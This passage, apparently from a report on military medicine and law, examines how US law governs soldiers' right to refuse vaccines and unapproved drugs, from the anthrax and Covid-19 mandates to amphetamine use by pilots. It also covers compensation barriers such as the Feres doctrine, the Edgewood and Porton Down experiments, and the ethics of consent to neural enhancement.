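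These safeguards have less legal force today than they had in 1999. In October 2004 Congress removed feasibility and best interests as grounds for a waiver under section 1107(f), leaving only national security. It also removed the president's duty to apply the FDA's criteria, a duty that had never covered waivers based on national security. Clinton's executive order commits the president to considering the criteria in national security cases, but any president can revoke it. The order also lets the Secretary request a waiver without meeting every criterion if meeting them all would significantly impair the mission. The statute still requires written notice before the first dose and an accurate medical record.

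### Refusing the anthrax vaccine

The first major dispute under the new law concerned the anthrax vaccine, which the National Institutes of Health had licensed in 1970. The Pentagon announced its vaccination programme in December 1997 and began vaccinating in March 1998. It planned to give 1.4 million active-duty personnel and 900,000 reservists six shots each over 18 months, followed by a yearly booster. Because the vaccine was already licensed, the Pentagon treated it like any other compulsory vaccination and sought neither consent nor a waiver.

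By November 2000, about 455,000 people had started the vaccine series and at least 442 had refused, or roughly one refusal for every thousand people who started, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Department of Defense Anthrax Vaccination* (Bowman, 2000). The true number of refusals may be higher. Kozaryn reported for the American Forces Press Service that the military did not specifically track refusals and took its figures from disciplinary cases. People who refused received counselling first. If they still declined, a commander could impose nonjudicial punishment (a penalty without a trial), discharge them or send them to a court-martial.

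Penalties for refusing the anthrax vaccine varied widely. The Los Angeles Times' *Sailors Punished Over Anthrax Shots* reported that the first person discharged was a Marine private, Rafal Zelek, who in March 1999 received a demotion, 30 days' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. The Air Force discharged an airman, Jeffrey Bettendorf, under "other than honorable conditions" without confining him. Eight Marines refused at one camp on Okinawa, and six accepted nonjudicial punishment. Stars and Stripes' *Refusing anthrax shot means disobeying order* reported that the other two asked for courts-martial. One of them, Lance Corporal Jason Stonewall, received 90 days' confinement, a reduction to private and a $1,500 loss of pay.

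Many reservists could also avoid the vaccine by leaving. In 2000, a survey by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the vaccine was driving trained pilots and aircrew out of the Guard and Reserve. Between September 1998 and September 2000, 16 percent of them changed units, became inactive or left, although some did so for other reasons. The count of refusals therefore understates how many people objected.

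Courts gave little help to service members who refused the anthrax vaccine. In *Bates v. Rumsfeld* (2002), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected a challenge to military discipline over the vaccine. In *United States v. Kisala* (2006), the highest military court upheld a soldier's conviction for refusing it. Many of those punished later tried to clear their records, but nobody knows how many succeeded. When reporters asked about these appeals, the Army, Navy and Air Force could confirm only two specific cases, according to Defense News' *Troops who refused anthrax vaccine paid a high price* (2021).

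### Doe v. Rumsfeld

In March 2003 six people, including active-duty troops, National Guard members and civilian contractors, sued under the pseudonyms John and Jane Doe. Three of them had already begun the shots. They accepted that the vaccine was licensed for anthrax caught through the skin, but argued that the Pentagon was using it against inhaled anthrax, the form expected in an attack, without approval for that use. If they were right, section 1107 required either consent or a presidential waiver.

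The evidence for the vaccine came mainly from a trial in the 1950s among 1,249 workers at mills that processed goat hair. There were 26 cases of anthrax, three of them in the vaccinated group, and the vaccine's estimated effectiveness was 92.5 percent. But only five people caught the disease by breathing it in. All five were unvaccinated, but five cases are too few to support a statistical conclusion. An expert panel reported in 1980 that the trial could not show whether the vaccine protected against inhaled anthrax. In 1985 the FDA proposed to classify the vaccine as safe and effective on that panel's advice, but it had not issued a final order when the plaintiffs sued.

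The Pentagon's own documents also weakened its case. In 1995 an Army command wrote that the vaccine had no licence for the airborne exposure expected in biological warfare. The next year, the manufacturer applied to investigate adding that use to the licence. In 1997 a Pentagon official asked the FDA whether it objected to reading the existing licence more broadly, and an FDA deputy commissioner replied that this reading was "not inconsistent with the current label."

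In *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2003), Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia was not persuaded by this wording and held that a letter from one official was not a formal decision by the agency. He found that the plaintiffs would probably win and, on December 22, barred the Pentagon from vaccinating service members without their consent or a presidential waiver.

The government argued that judges should not intervene, an argument the trial judge in the Gulf War case had accepted. Judge Sullivan replied that the Secretary of Defense had ordered the programme from headquarters, so reviewing it would not interfere with commanders in the field. He also doubted the government's warning that asking for consent would disrupt the forces, but added that the Pentagon could ask for a waiver if the need was urgent.

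Eight days later the FDA announced a final order finding that the vaccine worked regardless of how a person was exposed. Judge Sullivan lifted the injunction for everyone except the six plaintiffs. The following October, in *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2004) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he struck down the FDA's order on procedural grounds. The public had last been able to comment in 1986, when the proposal concerned mill workers and laboratory staff, and the FDA had since relied on studies done after that date. He issued a permanent injunction covering everyone in the programme, to last until the FDA followed the correct procedure.

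Many of the refusers worried about the vaccine's safety, but the judge did not rule on it. Soldiers won the right to refuse because the FDA had not held a proper comment period. The vaccine's label had once listed an adverse reaction rate of 0.2 percent, which was later revised to between 5 and 35 percent. The government counted 105 serious reactions among more than 830,000 recipients.

### Emergency authorisation and the right to refuse

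For the anthrax vaccine, the Pentagon used a newer route, emergency use authorisation, instead of asking the president for a waiver. This route lets the FDA permit an unapproved product, or an unapproved use of an approved one, during a declared emergency. The FDA needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the product may be effective, but it must also find that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The vaccine's authorisation was the first the FDA issued and took effect on January 27, 2005.

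The FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Anthrax Vaccine Adsorbed* (2005) required the military to let people refuse the vaccine without damage to their careers. It prohibited any punishment or adverse personnel action against those who declined, so the military could not discharge them or treat them as unfit to deploy. Leaders could still strongly recommend the vaccine and warn that an unprotected soldier might endanger the unit. By the Pentagon's account, about half of those offered the vaccine under the voluntary programme declined it. The very low refusal rate under the mandate had therefore reflected the penalties more than the troops' confidence in the vaccine.

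In the military, such products fall under a separate statute, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 1107a*, which protects a service member's right to be told that they can accept or refuse the product. Only the president can waive this requirement, by determining in writing that complying with it is not in the interests of national security. Troops must still receive information about the product, but if time is short, it can come up to 30 days after they take it. When the authorisation rests on a military emergency, most of section 1107 does not apply, including the Secretary's duty to notify Congress of a waiver. A president would therefore face fewer checks under section 1107a than under section 1107.

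After taking public comments, the FDA issued a new final order in December 2005, *Biological Products; Bacterial Vaccines and Toxoids; Implementation of Efficacy Review*, which again classified the vaccine as safe and effective against every form of anthrax. The services kept the programme voluntary for the time being, according to the Air Education and Training Command. In October 2006, the Pentagon announced that compulsory shots would return.

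Eight service members challenged the new order and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Rempfer v. Sharfstein* (2009). They argued that the old trial could not prove that the vaccine worked against inhaled anthrax and had tested an earlier version of it, but they did not dispute the vaccine's safety. The FDA replied that anthrax bacteria make the same toxins however they enter the body, and that the vaccine prompts antibodies that neutralise those toxins. Experiments in rabbits and macaques supported this. Judge Merrick Garland accepted that the five inhalation cases proved little by themselves, but deferred to the FDA's scientific judgement that they did not need separate analysis. The plaintiffs had given the agency no contrary scientific evidence. Garland also accepted the FDA's finding, based on animal tests and clinical data, that the earlier and current versions were comparable.

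### The Covid-19 mandate

The first Covid-19 vaccines also arrived under emergency authorisation, in December 2020, and the Pentagon made them voluntary. At least a third of troops had declined by February 2021, according to Navy Times' *The shadow of anthrax* (2021). Leaders could not punish them for declining, but the services rewarded vaccination with fewer limits on movement before deployment and permission to work without a mask. For a sailor facing weeks of restricted movement, the incentive could be strong.

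On August 9, 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said he would ask President Joe Biden for a waiver by mid-September or order vaccination as soon as the FDA approved a vaccine, whichever came first. The FDA approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on August 23. Austin issued the order the next day and limited the mandate to fully licensed vaccines, so he did not need a waiver.

Some troops argued that they were still being offered vials labeled for emergency use. The FDA considered the emergency-use and licensed formulations medically interchangeable but legally distinct. A federal judge in Florida doubted that medical equivalence settled the legal question, but declined to halt the mandate.

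Religious objectors did better under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which requires the government to show a compelling reason before it substantially burdens a person's religious practice. In January 2022 a judge in Texas barred the Navy from enforcing the vaccine mandate against 35 members of its special warfare units. The Supreme Court narrowed that ruling in March, letting the Navy consider vaccination when deploying and assigning them. In November a federal appeals court upheld an injunction protecting thousands of Air Force members with similar objections. These plaintiffs' claims did not depend on drug law, so they could win even though the vaccine had full approval.

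The services discharged about 8,700 people for refusing the vaccine, according to a later Pentagon count, and more than 3,000 of them received less than an honourable discharge. In December 2021, Congress had restricted discharges for refusal to honourable or general, which ruled out the bad-conduct discharge that Zelek had received. By the time the mandate ended, 96 percent of the active and reserve forces were fully vaccinated.

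Congress ended the mandate through a defence act signed in December 2022, which required Austin to rescind it. He did so on January 10, 2023. The repeal did not automatically reinstate anyone, and only 43 of those discharged had returned by October 2023. President Donald Trump described the mandate as unfair and unnecessary, and on January 27, 2025, he ordered the military to offer reinstatement, at their former rank and with full back pay, to people discharged solely for refusing the vaccine. Those who had left voluntarily to avoid it could also return at their former rank, but the order did not promise them back pay. The remedy came from a change of policy because no court had held that the basic order to take an approved vaccine was unlawful.

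### Approval and the president's signature

No president is publicly known to have signed a waiver under section 1107 or section 1107a. A waiver under section 1107 would normally leave a public record, because Congress must be told and the Pentagon must publish a notice, though secrecy could delay the notice. Section 1107a has no such requirements, so the lack of a record is weaker evidence that no president has signed a waiver under it. But the Pentagon did not use a waiver in the two cases where it had most reason to seek one. It made the anthrax vaccine voluntary until the FDA had finished its work, and it ordered the Covid-19 vaccine only after approval.

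Apart from the religious cases, the outcome depended mainly on the product's regulatory status. The Pentagon may order troops to take an approved product for its approved use, whatever their reasons for objecting. To give them an unapproved product, it needs their consent or the president's signature. The anthrax vaccine moved between these categories several times in under three years, while the vaccine and the troops' reasons for refusing it stayed much the same.

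Approval does not establish that a particular soldier should have no choice, so a mandate still needs a military justification of its own.

Because approval carries so much legal weight, it matters who grants it. *Enhanced Engagement* (Kelly, 2023) describes the Pentagon as dependent on the FDA's independent evaluation of the medical products that its missions require. In 2017 Congress nearly loosened this dependence. A defence act added a separate authority over emergency products to section 1107a, intended to reduce deaths and injuries from "agents of war", but a second law signed the same day deleted that authority. Congress instead widened the FDA's power to authorise such products for the military and told the agency to work faster on the Pentagon's priorities.

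## What a service member can claim when a mandated product does harm

Approval and waivers determine whether a soldier can refuse a product, but separate rules cover who pays if the soldier takes it and falls ill. In the United States, these rules protect the government from most lawsuits by its own forces, so injured members rely mainly on disability benefits.

### The Feres doctrine

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for negligence much as they could sue a private person. It excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime, but has no general exclusion for service members. The Supreme Court created one in 1950 in Feres v. United States, holding that the government is not liable when a service member's injury results from activity "incident to service." The decision covered three claims, one over a fatal barracks fire and two over the work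 of Army surgeons.

The Court's reasons for barring these suits have changed over the years, and in 1987 it settled on three. First, the relationship between the government and its forces is distinctively federal, so it should not depend on the negligence law of whichever state a soldier is posted to. Second, Congress already provides disability and death benefits. Third, lawsuits would draw judges into sensitive military matters and damage discipline. The second reason is weak, because a year before Feres the Court let off-duty soldiers sue even though they were entitled to benefits. Discipline has become the main justification.

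Courts apply the doctrine well beyond military decisions. In April 2021 Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck was riding home for lunch from a Missouri air base when a government employee, distracted by her phone, turned a van into his path and killed him. The driver pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, but the courts dismissed his widow's suit, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in *Beck v. United States* (Sotomayor, 2025). Justice Sonia Sotomayor called Feres "difficult to justify" but left the matter to Congress, which had repeatedly considered changing the rule. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, as he had that February in *Carter v. United States* (Thomas, 2025), arguing that the exception has no basis in the statute's text. He added that Beck was under no orders when he died, an argument that a soldier wearing a headset on a commander's order could not make.

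### United States v. Stanley

In February 1958 James Stanley, an Army master sergeant, volunteered for what he thought was a test of protective clothing. At an Army laboratory in Maryland, researchers secretly gave him LSD four times that month. According to his complaint, he then suffered hallucinations and memory loss, and sometimes woke at night and beat his wife and children without remembering it later. The Army discharged him in 1969, and his marriage ended a year later. He learned about the LSD only in December 1975, when the Army asked him to help with a follow-up study of the test subjects, whom it called volunteers.

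Feres barred Stanley's negligence claim, so he sued individual officials for violating his constitutional rights. In *United States v. Stanley* (1987), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that claim too. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion extended the Feres test to constitutional claims for damages, even against civilians who had never commanded the plaintiff. Scalia admitted that the Court could have allowed suits that posed no threat to discipline, but he thought that identifying them would itself disrupt the forces, because officers would have to testify about their commands. He called the choice "essentially a policy judgment" and considered it irrelevant whether Stanley had any other adequate remedy.

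Soldiers can still ask a court to stop a violation, as the anthrax vaccine plaintiffs did in 2003, but this is of little use to someone who does not know about the violation or whose symptoms appear years later.

Justice William Brennan, in dissent, said the need for instant obedience was irrelevant to a suit against officials who were not Stanley's superiors. He thought their ordinary immunity, which does not cover knowing violations of clear rights, protected them enough. He also quoted a 1959 Army intelligence study, which noted that anyone claiming injury from LSD would have to prove the cause and that proper security could conceal the drug's use. Brennan took this to mean the Army could escape liability through a cover-up.

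Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that Feres principles normally bar constitutional claims, but she considered the alleged conduct "so far beyond the bounds of human decency" that it could not be part of the military mission. Her exception covered experiments on unwitting people outside combat, training or any military emergency. It would not have helped troops who took pyridostigmine under threat of nerve gas, and it would probably not help a soldier injured by an openly issued brain device. Stanley eventually received about $400,000, but only because Congress passed a private law for him.

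### The Edgewood veterans

Stanley was one of tens of thousands of test subjects. More than 60,000 service members took part in chemical weapons experiments by the end of the Second World War, according to the appeals court in *Vietnam Veterans of America v. CIA* (Fletcher and Wallace, 2016). Between 1955 and 1975 the military exposed about 6,700 more people to over 250 chemical and biological agents. Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland was the best-known site.

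Former subjects and veterans' groups sued in 2009. They asked for information and medical care instead of damages, so Feres did not bar the case. They relied on Army Regulation 70-25, the Army's rules for research. Since 1988, the regulation had required commanders to give volunteers any new information affecting their well-being, even after the research ended. It also authorised "all necessary medical care" for injury or disease resulting from the research.

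The Army replied that the duty to warn applied only to experiments after 1988, and that the duty to provide medical care ended with each experiment. The court rejected both readings. The Army had stopped large-scale chemical tests in 1975, so a duty limited to tests after 1988 would have protected nobody. A volunteer who fell ill the day after an experiment would have had no right to treatment under the Army's reading of the care provision.

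In 2013 the trial judge, Claudia Wilken, had ordered the Army to provide information but declined to order medical care because veterans could seek it from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The appeals court held that care from another agency did not excuse the Army from providing it. Judge Wallace agreed about the information but dissented on care, because he did not think the regulation's wording gave the Army a command that a court could enforce.

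In April 2017 Wilken set out a procedure in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Injunction Regarding the Provision of Medical Care* (2017). Applicants had to supply a diagnosis and records of their participation. A panel of at least three medical professionals then had 120 days to decide whether a reasonable person could find that the research had caused the illness. The panel could consider that the tests were more than 40 years old and that the records might be incomplete.

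*Army's Status Report Pursuant to Medical Care Injunction* (2022) shows that only 184 people had applied to the U.S. Army for care by the end of 2021. The panel reviewed 136 applications and approved care for at least one condition in 80 of them. Another 44 were closed because the veteran had died or withdrawn. Many eligible people had died before the programme began, but the Army's outreach was also poor. KPBS's *Army To Provide Medical Care For Thousands Of Veterans* (2017) describes a form letter sent to Frank Rochelle, who had hallucinated for nearly two days after an injection in 1968. He still knew the drug only by a code name, and the letter did not identify it.

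The Edgewood orders depend on a regulation about research volunteers, so a soldier injured by a product that the Army classed as treatment or equipment could not rely on them.

### Benefits and malpractice claims

VA disability compensation is the main remedy for most injured veterans, and it does not require proof of negligence. A veteran needs a current disability, an event or exposure during service, and evidence linking the two. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the VA must give the veteran the benefit of the doubt. The monthly payment depends on how severe the disability is.

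The law presumes that some conditions are linked to service. For example, a Gulf War veteran with a qualifying unexplained chronic illness does not have to prove that pyridostigmine caused it, a question researchers have been unable to settle. No comparable presumption covers brain stimulation or implants.

Secrecy can delay a claim for decades. A soldier named Taylor volunteered at Edgewood and swore an oath of secrecy on pain of court-martial. The Army released him from the oath in 2006, and the VA received his claim for benefits in February 2007. It found him totally disabled but paid him only from that month, although he had left the Army in 1971. The Congressional Research Service's *Taylor v. McDonough* (2023) explains that a federal appeals court ruled that the oath had unconstitutionally kept him from the only body that could award the benefits. The court ordered the VA to pay him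 from the date that would have applied without the oath.

The court expected such cases to be very rare. In *Richard J. Ley v. Denis McDonough*, the veterans' court refused to backdate benefits for a man who said VA staff had failed to tell him of his diagnosis. The Taylor ruling might help a veteran of a classified brain-interface programme, but probably not a veteran whose doctors simply told them too little.

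Disability benefits also pay nothing for a violation of rights that leaves no disabling injury, as Brennan pointed out in Stanley's case. If a commander misused a soldier's brain data to deny a promotion, the soldier might have a complaint about the decision but no disability to claim for.

Congress opened another route in 2019 by allowing service members to apply to the Pentagon for compensation for malpractice by its medical staff. They cannot challenge the Pentagon's decision in court. The negligence must have occurred in a military hospital or clinic, and the Pentagon must normally receive the claim within two years. A claim could cover a surgeon's careless placement of an implant, but not a commander's decision to require the implant or a fault in its design.

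### Suing the manufacturer

Feres does not protect private companies, but they have defences of their own. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter blamed the design of its escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

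In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court limited military contractors' protection from lawsuits. Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded by a suicide bomber in Afghanistan in 2016, sued the company that had employed the attacker on the base. Lower courts dismissed his negligence claims because they arose in a war zone. The justices revived them by six votes to three, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) explains that under the new test, such a suit can proceed if the government neither required nor authorised the contractor's conduct. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that such suits could intrude on wartime decisions.

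Under these two rulings, a company that built a headset for the Army would have a good defence unless it departed from the current the Army specified or hid test results showing seizures.

In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the design or labelling of medical devices that had passed the FDA's full premarket approval, which high-risk implants usually need. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements. Approval could therefore strengthen the case for requiring soldiers to use a device while blocking their suits against its manufacturer. The PREP Act of 2005 protects makers of anthrax vaccine and other products used against declared health threats from liability, except for wilful misconduct. A device meant only to improve concentration would probably not qualify.

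### Porton Down

British scientists also tested nerve agents on servicemen at Porton Down in Wiltshire. In May 1953 they put liquid sarin on the arm of Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman, and he died. The Independent's *Porton Down volunteer 'unlawfully killed'* reports that he was one of 349 volunteers exposed to sarin in tests meant to establish the lethal dose. An inquest in 1953 recorded death by misadventure, but a second in 2004 found that he had been unlawfully killed.

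The Ministry of Defence challenged that verdict and then settled in 2006, accepting it on the ground of gross negligence. The settlement did not resolve whether Maddison had consented. His family said he believed he was helping to find a cure for the common cold, while the government maintained he had given informed consent, according to The Independent's *MoD reaches deal on nerve gas death*. Nobody faced trial, and Statewatch's *Cover-up over Porton Down "volunteer" sarin experiments* reports that prosecutors had already advised against criminal charges over the Porton Down experiments.

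Other veterans used the verdict to press their own claims. In January 2008 the ministry agreed to pay £3 million to 359 of them, or about £8,400 each, and apologised in Parliament. About 300 more had received compensation by December 2010, according to *Porton Down Veterans*, an account by Leigh Day, the claimants' solicitors. The sums were modest for injuries that some men said had lasted half a century, but the American test subjects won no damages in their class action.

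Britain once had its own version of Feres, in section 10 of the Crown Proceedings Act 1947. Parliament lifted the bar in 1987, but only for later injuries, so it still applied to the Porton Down veterans' claims. British personnel can now sue the ministry for negligence as well as claim no-fault compensation. Courts still reject claims over decisions made during active combat, though in 2013 the UK Supreme Court let families of soldiers killed in Iraq pursue claims about poor equipment and training. The government can revive the bar in a war or national emergency.

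### Whether compulsion creates a stronger duty

People who knowingly accept a risk usually bear some of the loss if things go wrong. A soldier under orders has not accepted the risk of a particular device, cannot choose a safer one, and usually knows less about it than the force does. Volunteers accept danger when they enlist, but they do so in return for care if they are hurt, so enlistment supports compensation for every service injury. A mandate is a further reason to compensate people even when the cause of their injury is uncertain, especially if the force failed to keep records that could have settled the matter. Presumptions of service connection do this, though they also mean paying some people whose illness had another cause.

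The objection that lawsuits interfere with command is strongest against suits over battlefield orders, because an officer who expects to defend a decision in court may hesitate when delay is deadly. It is much weaker against claims for medical care, warnings and no-fault benefits, which don't require a judge to decide whether an order was wise. In the Edgewood case, the government warned that an order to provide care would require a "broad restructuring of Army programs and operations," but the Army then received only 184 applications in more than four years.

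Damages suits against the government are harder to judge. Britain has allowed them since 1987 and did not revive its bar during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which suggests an army can function with them. Critics say the suits make commanders too cautious, and nobody can count the decisions officers changed for fear of one. But officials decide to buy a headset or approve its power settings months or years before a battle, and lawyers already review many of those decisions. Suits over them would interfere much less with command and could force the release of test results that a benefits claim would never reveal. The case for a stronger duty therefore supports allowing suits over development and procurement, while leaving injuries that result from combat orders to the benefits system.

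### An injured user today

Suppose the US Army orders a sergeant to wear a brain-stimulation headset, and the sergeant develops epilepsy. Feres would bar a negligence suit against the government, and Stanley would bar a constitutional claim for damages against the officials responsible. While still serving, the sergeant would receive military medical care and might qualify for disability retirement. After discharge, the sergeant could claim VA compensation, and would have a much better chance if the Army had recorded the device's settings and hours of use. If the first seizure came years later and those records were missing, the sergeant would have to prove the connection without the help of a legal presumption.

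The sergeant could seek extra compensation only if someone else had made a mistake. The manufacturer might owe it if the headset did not match its specification, or the Pentagon might if a military clinic had negligently missed the sergeant's history of seizures. A British sergeant with the same injury could also sue the Ministry of Defence for issuing an unsafe device.

An analyst who develops post-traumatic stress disorder after approving a mistaken strike that an AI aid recommended could claim VA benefits on the same terms. The Feres doctrine would almost certainly bar a suit against the government for requiring the analyst to use faulty software.

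## Whether a soldier's consent to enhancement can be free

American service members can refuse an unapproved drug unless the president waives that right. The right does little to make consent free if a soldier who refuses loses a career or the trust of the unit. Military pilots have faced this problem for decades with stimulant pills, the closest precedent for other kinds of neural augmentation.

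### The pilots' consent form

Both sides in the Second World War gave their troops amphetamines, and US forces in Vietnam received 225 million stimulant tablets between 1966 and 1969, according to Goodley's *Pharmacological performance enhancement and the military* (2020). The US Air Force came to rely on Dexedrine, a brand of dextroamphetamine that pilots called the "go pill". GulfLINK's *Use of Stimulant/Sedative Medications* (1996), a declassified Air Force summary, dates the practice to the early 1960s.

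After the Gulf War, the Air Force anonymously surveyed its deployed fighter pilots and received 464 replies, a return rate of about 43 percent. According to GulfLINK, 65 percent of respondents had used the pills during Desert Shield, and 61 percent of those users called them essential to the mission. Pilots who liked the pills may have been more willing to answer, but about a third of respondents had managed without them.

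The Air Force described taking the pills as voluntary. Pilots tried a dose on the ground first, received only enough for one mission and returned what they did not use. They also signed a form titled "Informed Consent For Operational Use of Dexedrine". The Toronto Star obtained the form and described it in *US Pilots Stay Up Taking 'Uppers'*, a story archived by the Media Awareness Project. Consent mattered legally because, without it, this unapproved use would probably have needed the president's signature.

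The consent form promised that a pilot who refused would not be punished. According to a newspaper story reposted on rave.ca, it also warned that a pilot who declined a flight surgeon's recommendation might be deemed unfit to fly. A commander has a good reason to ground an exhausted pilot, since a crash could kill other people too. But a pilot's career depends on flying, and someone else in the squadron must take a grounded pilot's mission. Whether grounding is a penalty depends on whether the pilot is grounded for fatigue or for the refusal itself. If even a rested pilot can't fly after refusing the pill, taking it is a condition of the post.

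Pressure also depends on what everyone else is doing. Navy pilots took the pills only three times in the first two years they were allowed to, and mostly relied on coffee, according to Military.com's *NAVY* (2003). A Navy pilot who declined them was therefore doing what nearly every other Navy pilot did. A January 2000 Department of Defense guide for Navy flight surgeons restricted stimulants to combat or exceptional need and required the squadron commander's authorisation. The two services flew different missions, so the Navy's low use does not prove that the Air Force could have done without the drug.

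### The Tarnak Farm bombing

On the night of April 17, 2002, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach of the Illinois Air National Guard were flying their F-16s back from a patrol over Afghanistan. Both had taken dextroamphetamine. Near Kandahar they saw gunfire on the ground, which came from Canadian soldiers training at Tarnak Farm. Schmidt asked permission to fire his cannon, and an air controller told him to hold fire. Schmidt then declared he was acting in self-defence and dropped a laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

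The Air Force charged both men with involuntary manslaughter and aggravated assault. According to Reason's *Dexedrine Defense*, they planned to argue that the Air Force had pressured them into taking pills that clouded their judgement. Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, told CNN (2003) that the pills were voluntary and had never affected his own judgement, but he expected them to feature in the defence. Media Awareness Project's *'Go' Pills for F-16 Pilots Get Close Look* reports that the defence relied less on the drug than on the Air Force's failure to tell the pilots about the Canadian exercise.

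A joint American and Canadian investigation had already blamed the pilots' lack of flight discipline and had not named the drug as a cause. In June 2003 the Air Force dropped the manslaughter and assault charges. Umbach received a reprimand and retired. In July 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty in a nonjudicial proceeding, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672.

The consent form made the pilots' argument harder, though nothing suggests that it decided the case. If the Air Force had ordered them to take an amphetamine, they could have argued that the Air Force had altered their judgement and should share the blame for what followed. The form presented the drug as the pilot's choice, although the Air Force had sanctioned it under its fatigue management programme, according to the Chatham House report. Formal consent therefore kept responsibility with the pilot, even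 though the commander could ground anyone who refused.

The form also covered only some of the people at risk. A pilot can accept a drug's danger to his or her own health, but cannot accept danger on behalf of soldiers on the ground. If the drug had impaired Schmidt's judgement, his signature would not have justified the risk to the Canadians. The Air Force would still have needed evidence that a medicated pilot was safer for them than a tired one.

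### Enlistment as consent in advance

One answer is that soldiers have already consented by enlisting. Volunteers know they will have to follow orders that may kill them, which some philosophers call an unlimited liability contract. Latheef and Henschke (2020), in *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?*, compare enlistment to broad consent, in which a person agrees once to a range of later decisions. On this view, a recruit who has accepted that an officer may order an attack on a machine gun can hardly object to a headset that makes the attack less dangerous. Latheef and Henschke think the argument works best for temporary devices that stay outside the body, which they consider as much military tools as medical interventions.

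Armed forces routinely override their members' wishes for the members' own good, and most people accept this. In 2008, the philosophers Jessica Wolfendale and Steve Clarke argued that anyone who accepts it needs a special reason to object when the forces do the same with experimental drugs, and they found the usual reasons inadequate.

Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College offers two replies in a chapter of *Developing the Super Soldier* (Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal, 2018). The first is that soldiers who accept some risks have not accepted every risk. The second is that it matters who creates the risk. An attacking enemy bears the moral burden of the danger in battle, but the chain of command creates the danger of a drug it orders soldiers to take.

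Commanders also create the danger in training, which seems to weaken the second reply. Pfaff answers that each training accident is preventable in principle, whereas a drug will harm a known percentage of the people who take it. This contrast is doubtful because an army that trains thousands of parachutists can also predict roughly how many will break a leg. His better point is that US soldiers must volunteer for parachute training. The Army does not treat enlistment as consent to unusually high risks, even familiar military ones.

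American law largely accepts the argument from enlistment for approved products, but not for unapproved ones. The argument fails for conscripts, and Latheef and Henschke admit that it is weak for recruits who joined because they were poor and had few other options. It is also weaker for enhancements with longer-lasting effects, because an implant or a change in the brain may outlast the enlistment contract.

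### Rank, comrades and secrecy

Some critics hold that soldiers cannot give valid consent to enhancement at all. James Ness and Steve Kornguth argue that informed consent is incompatible with being subject to higher authority, and that nobody can understand long-term consequences that scientists do not yet know. Latheef and Henschke distinguish pressure from superiors, who can punish disobedience, from pressure from comrades, who have no formal power but whose good opinion matters to soldiers. Privacy would make it easier to refuse, but a small team usually finds out who has accepted a device.

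Soldiers have been compared with prisoners, who receive extra protection in research. The comparison has limits, since most soldiers in volunteer armies chose to join and will eventually leave. But a soldier may believe that refusing would betray friends, which is a pressure prisoners don't usually face.

Secrecy also makes informed consent harder. Chatham House explains that the British government has a duty to seek soldiers' voluntary and informed consent to medical procedures, but that secrecy can keep them from learning what they need to know. A soldier who joins a classified programme may be unable to show the paperwork to an outside doctor or discuss the decision at home.

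Danger can distort the choice even when nobody applies pressure. German troops in the Second World War took Pervitin, a methamphetamine, although they knew it could harm them later. Pfaff quotes a bomber pilot: "Who cares when you are doomed to come down at any moment anyway?" A rational soldier will accept almost any side effect that is less bad than death, so better information would not change the decision. Pfaff concludes that informed consent in such a case is possible but irrelevant.

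Cancer patients also choose between bad options, and doctors accept their consent to harsh treatment. But the doctor did not cause the cancer, while an army that offers a soldier protection has usually sent the soldier into the danger, as in the Gulf War.

Many troops declined the anthrax and Covid-19 vaccines while these were voluntary, so soldiers clearly can refuse when there are no penalties and many others refuse too. These campaigns covered the whole force, so each soldier who refused could point to many others who also refused. Declining a stimulant would be much harder for a soldier in a four-person team if the other three accepted it.

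Treating all military consent as invalid would also harm soldiers, because they could not join a trial of an experimental treatment for their own injuries, even when standard treatments had failed.

### Conditions for a real choice

A middle position is that consent can be free if the force changes the circumstances in which it asks. Pfaff sets three conditions for what he calls offensive enhancements, which make a soldier better at attacking:

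- the soldier must have the option of refusing;
- the soldier must know the risks;
- a soldier who refuses must not have to face as much danger as those who accept.

The last condition removes the threat that made the German pilot's choice so easy. It also complicates the case against the Dexedrine form, because grounding a pilot who refuses keeps that pilot out of danger. Grounding can protect a pilot from coercion but still damage a career, so a fair scheme would have to excuse the pilot from the mission without counting the refusal against promotion or future assignments. Even then, other pilots would have to fly in the refuser's place. Goodley warns that commanders may have to choose between giving the drug to nobody and letting some troops carry extra risk, which could divide the unit.

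Pfaff is more willing to allow compulsion for defensive enhancements, which protect against a danger the enemy has created. He borrows a test from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, who holds that it can be fair to act on people without their consent if nobody ends up worse off and at least one person ends up better off. In a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, an officer is about to shoot twenty villagers but will release nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. If Jim picks at random, each villager's chance of survival rises from zero to nineteen in twenty. The villagers never agreed to this, but they could regard it as fair.

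For pyridostigmine, the test concerns soldiers before an attack, when all those within range are in similar danger and nobody knows who will be hit. It would then be rational for everyone to take the tablets. Iraq did not use nerve gas against the soldiers, so the tablets protected nobody and made some people ill, but Pfaff thinks fairness depends on what people could know beforehand. His conclusion requires good evidence that the drug works against the expected weapon, which the Pentagon had for soman but not for sarin. The line between defence and attack is also unclear for neural augmentation, because a device that keeps a sentry alert protects the unit at night but also lets a commander order a longer advance.

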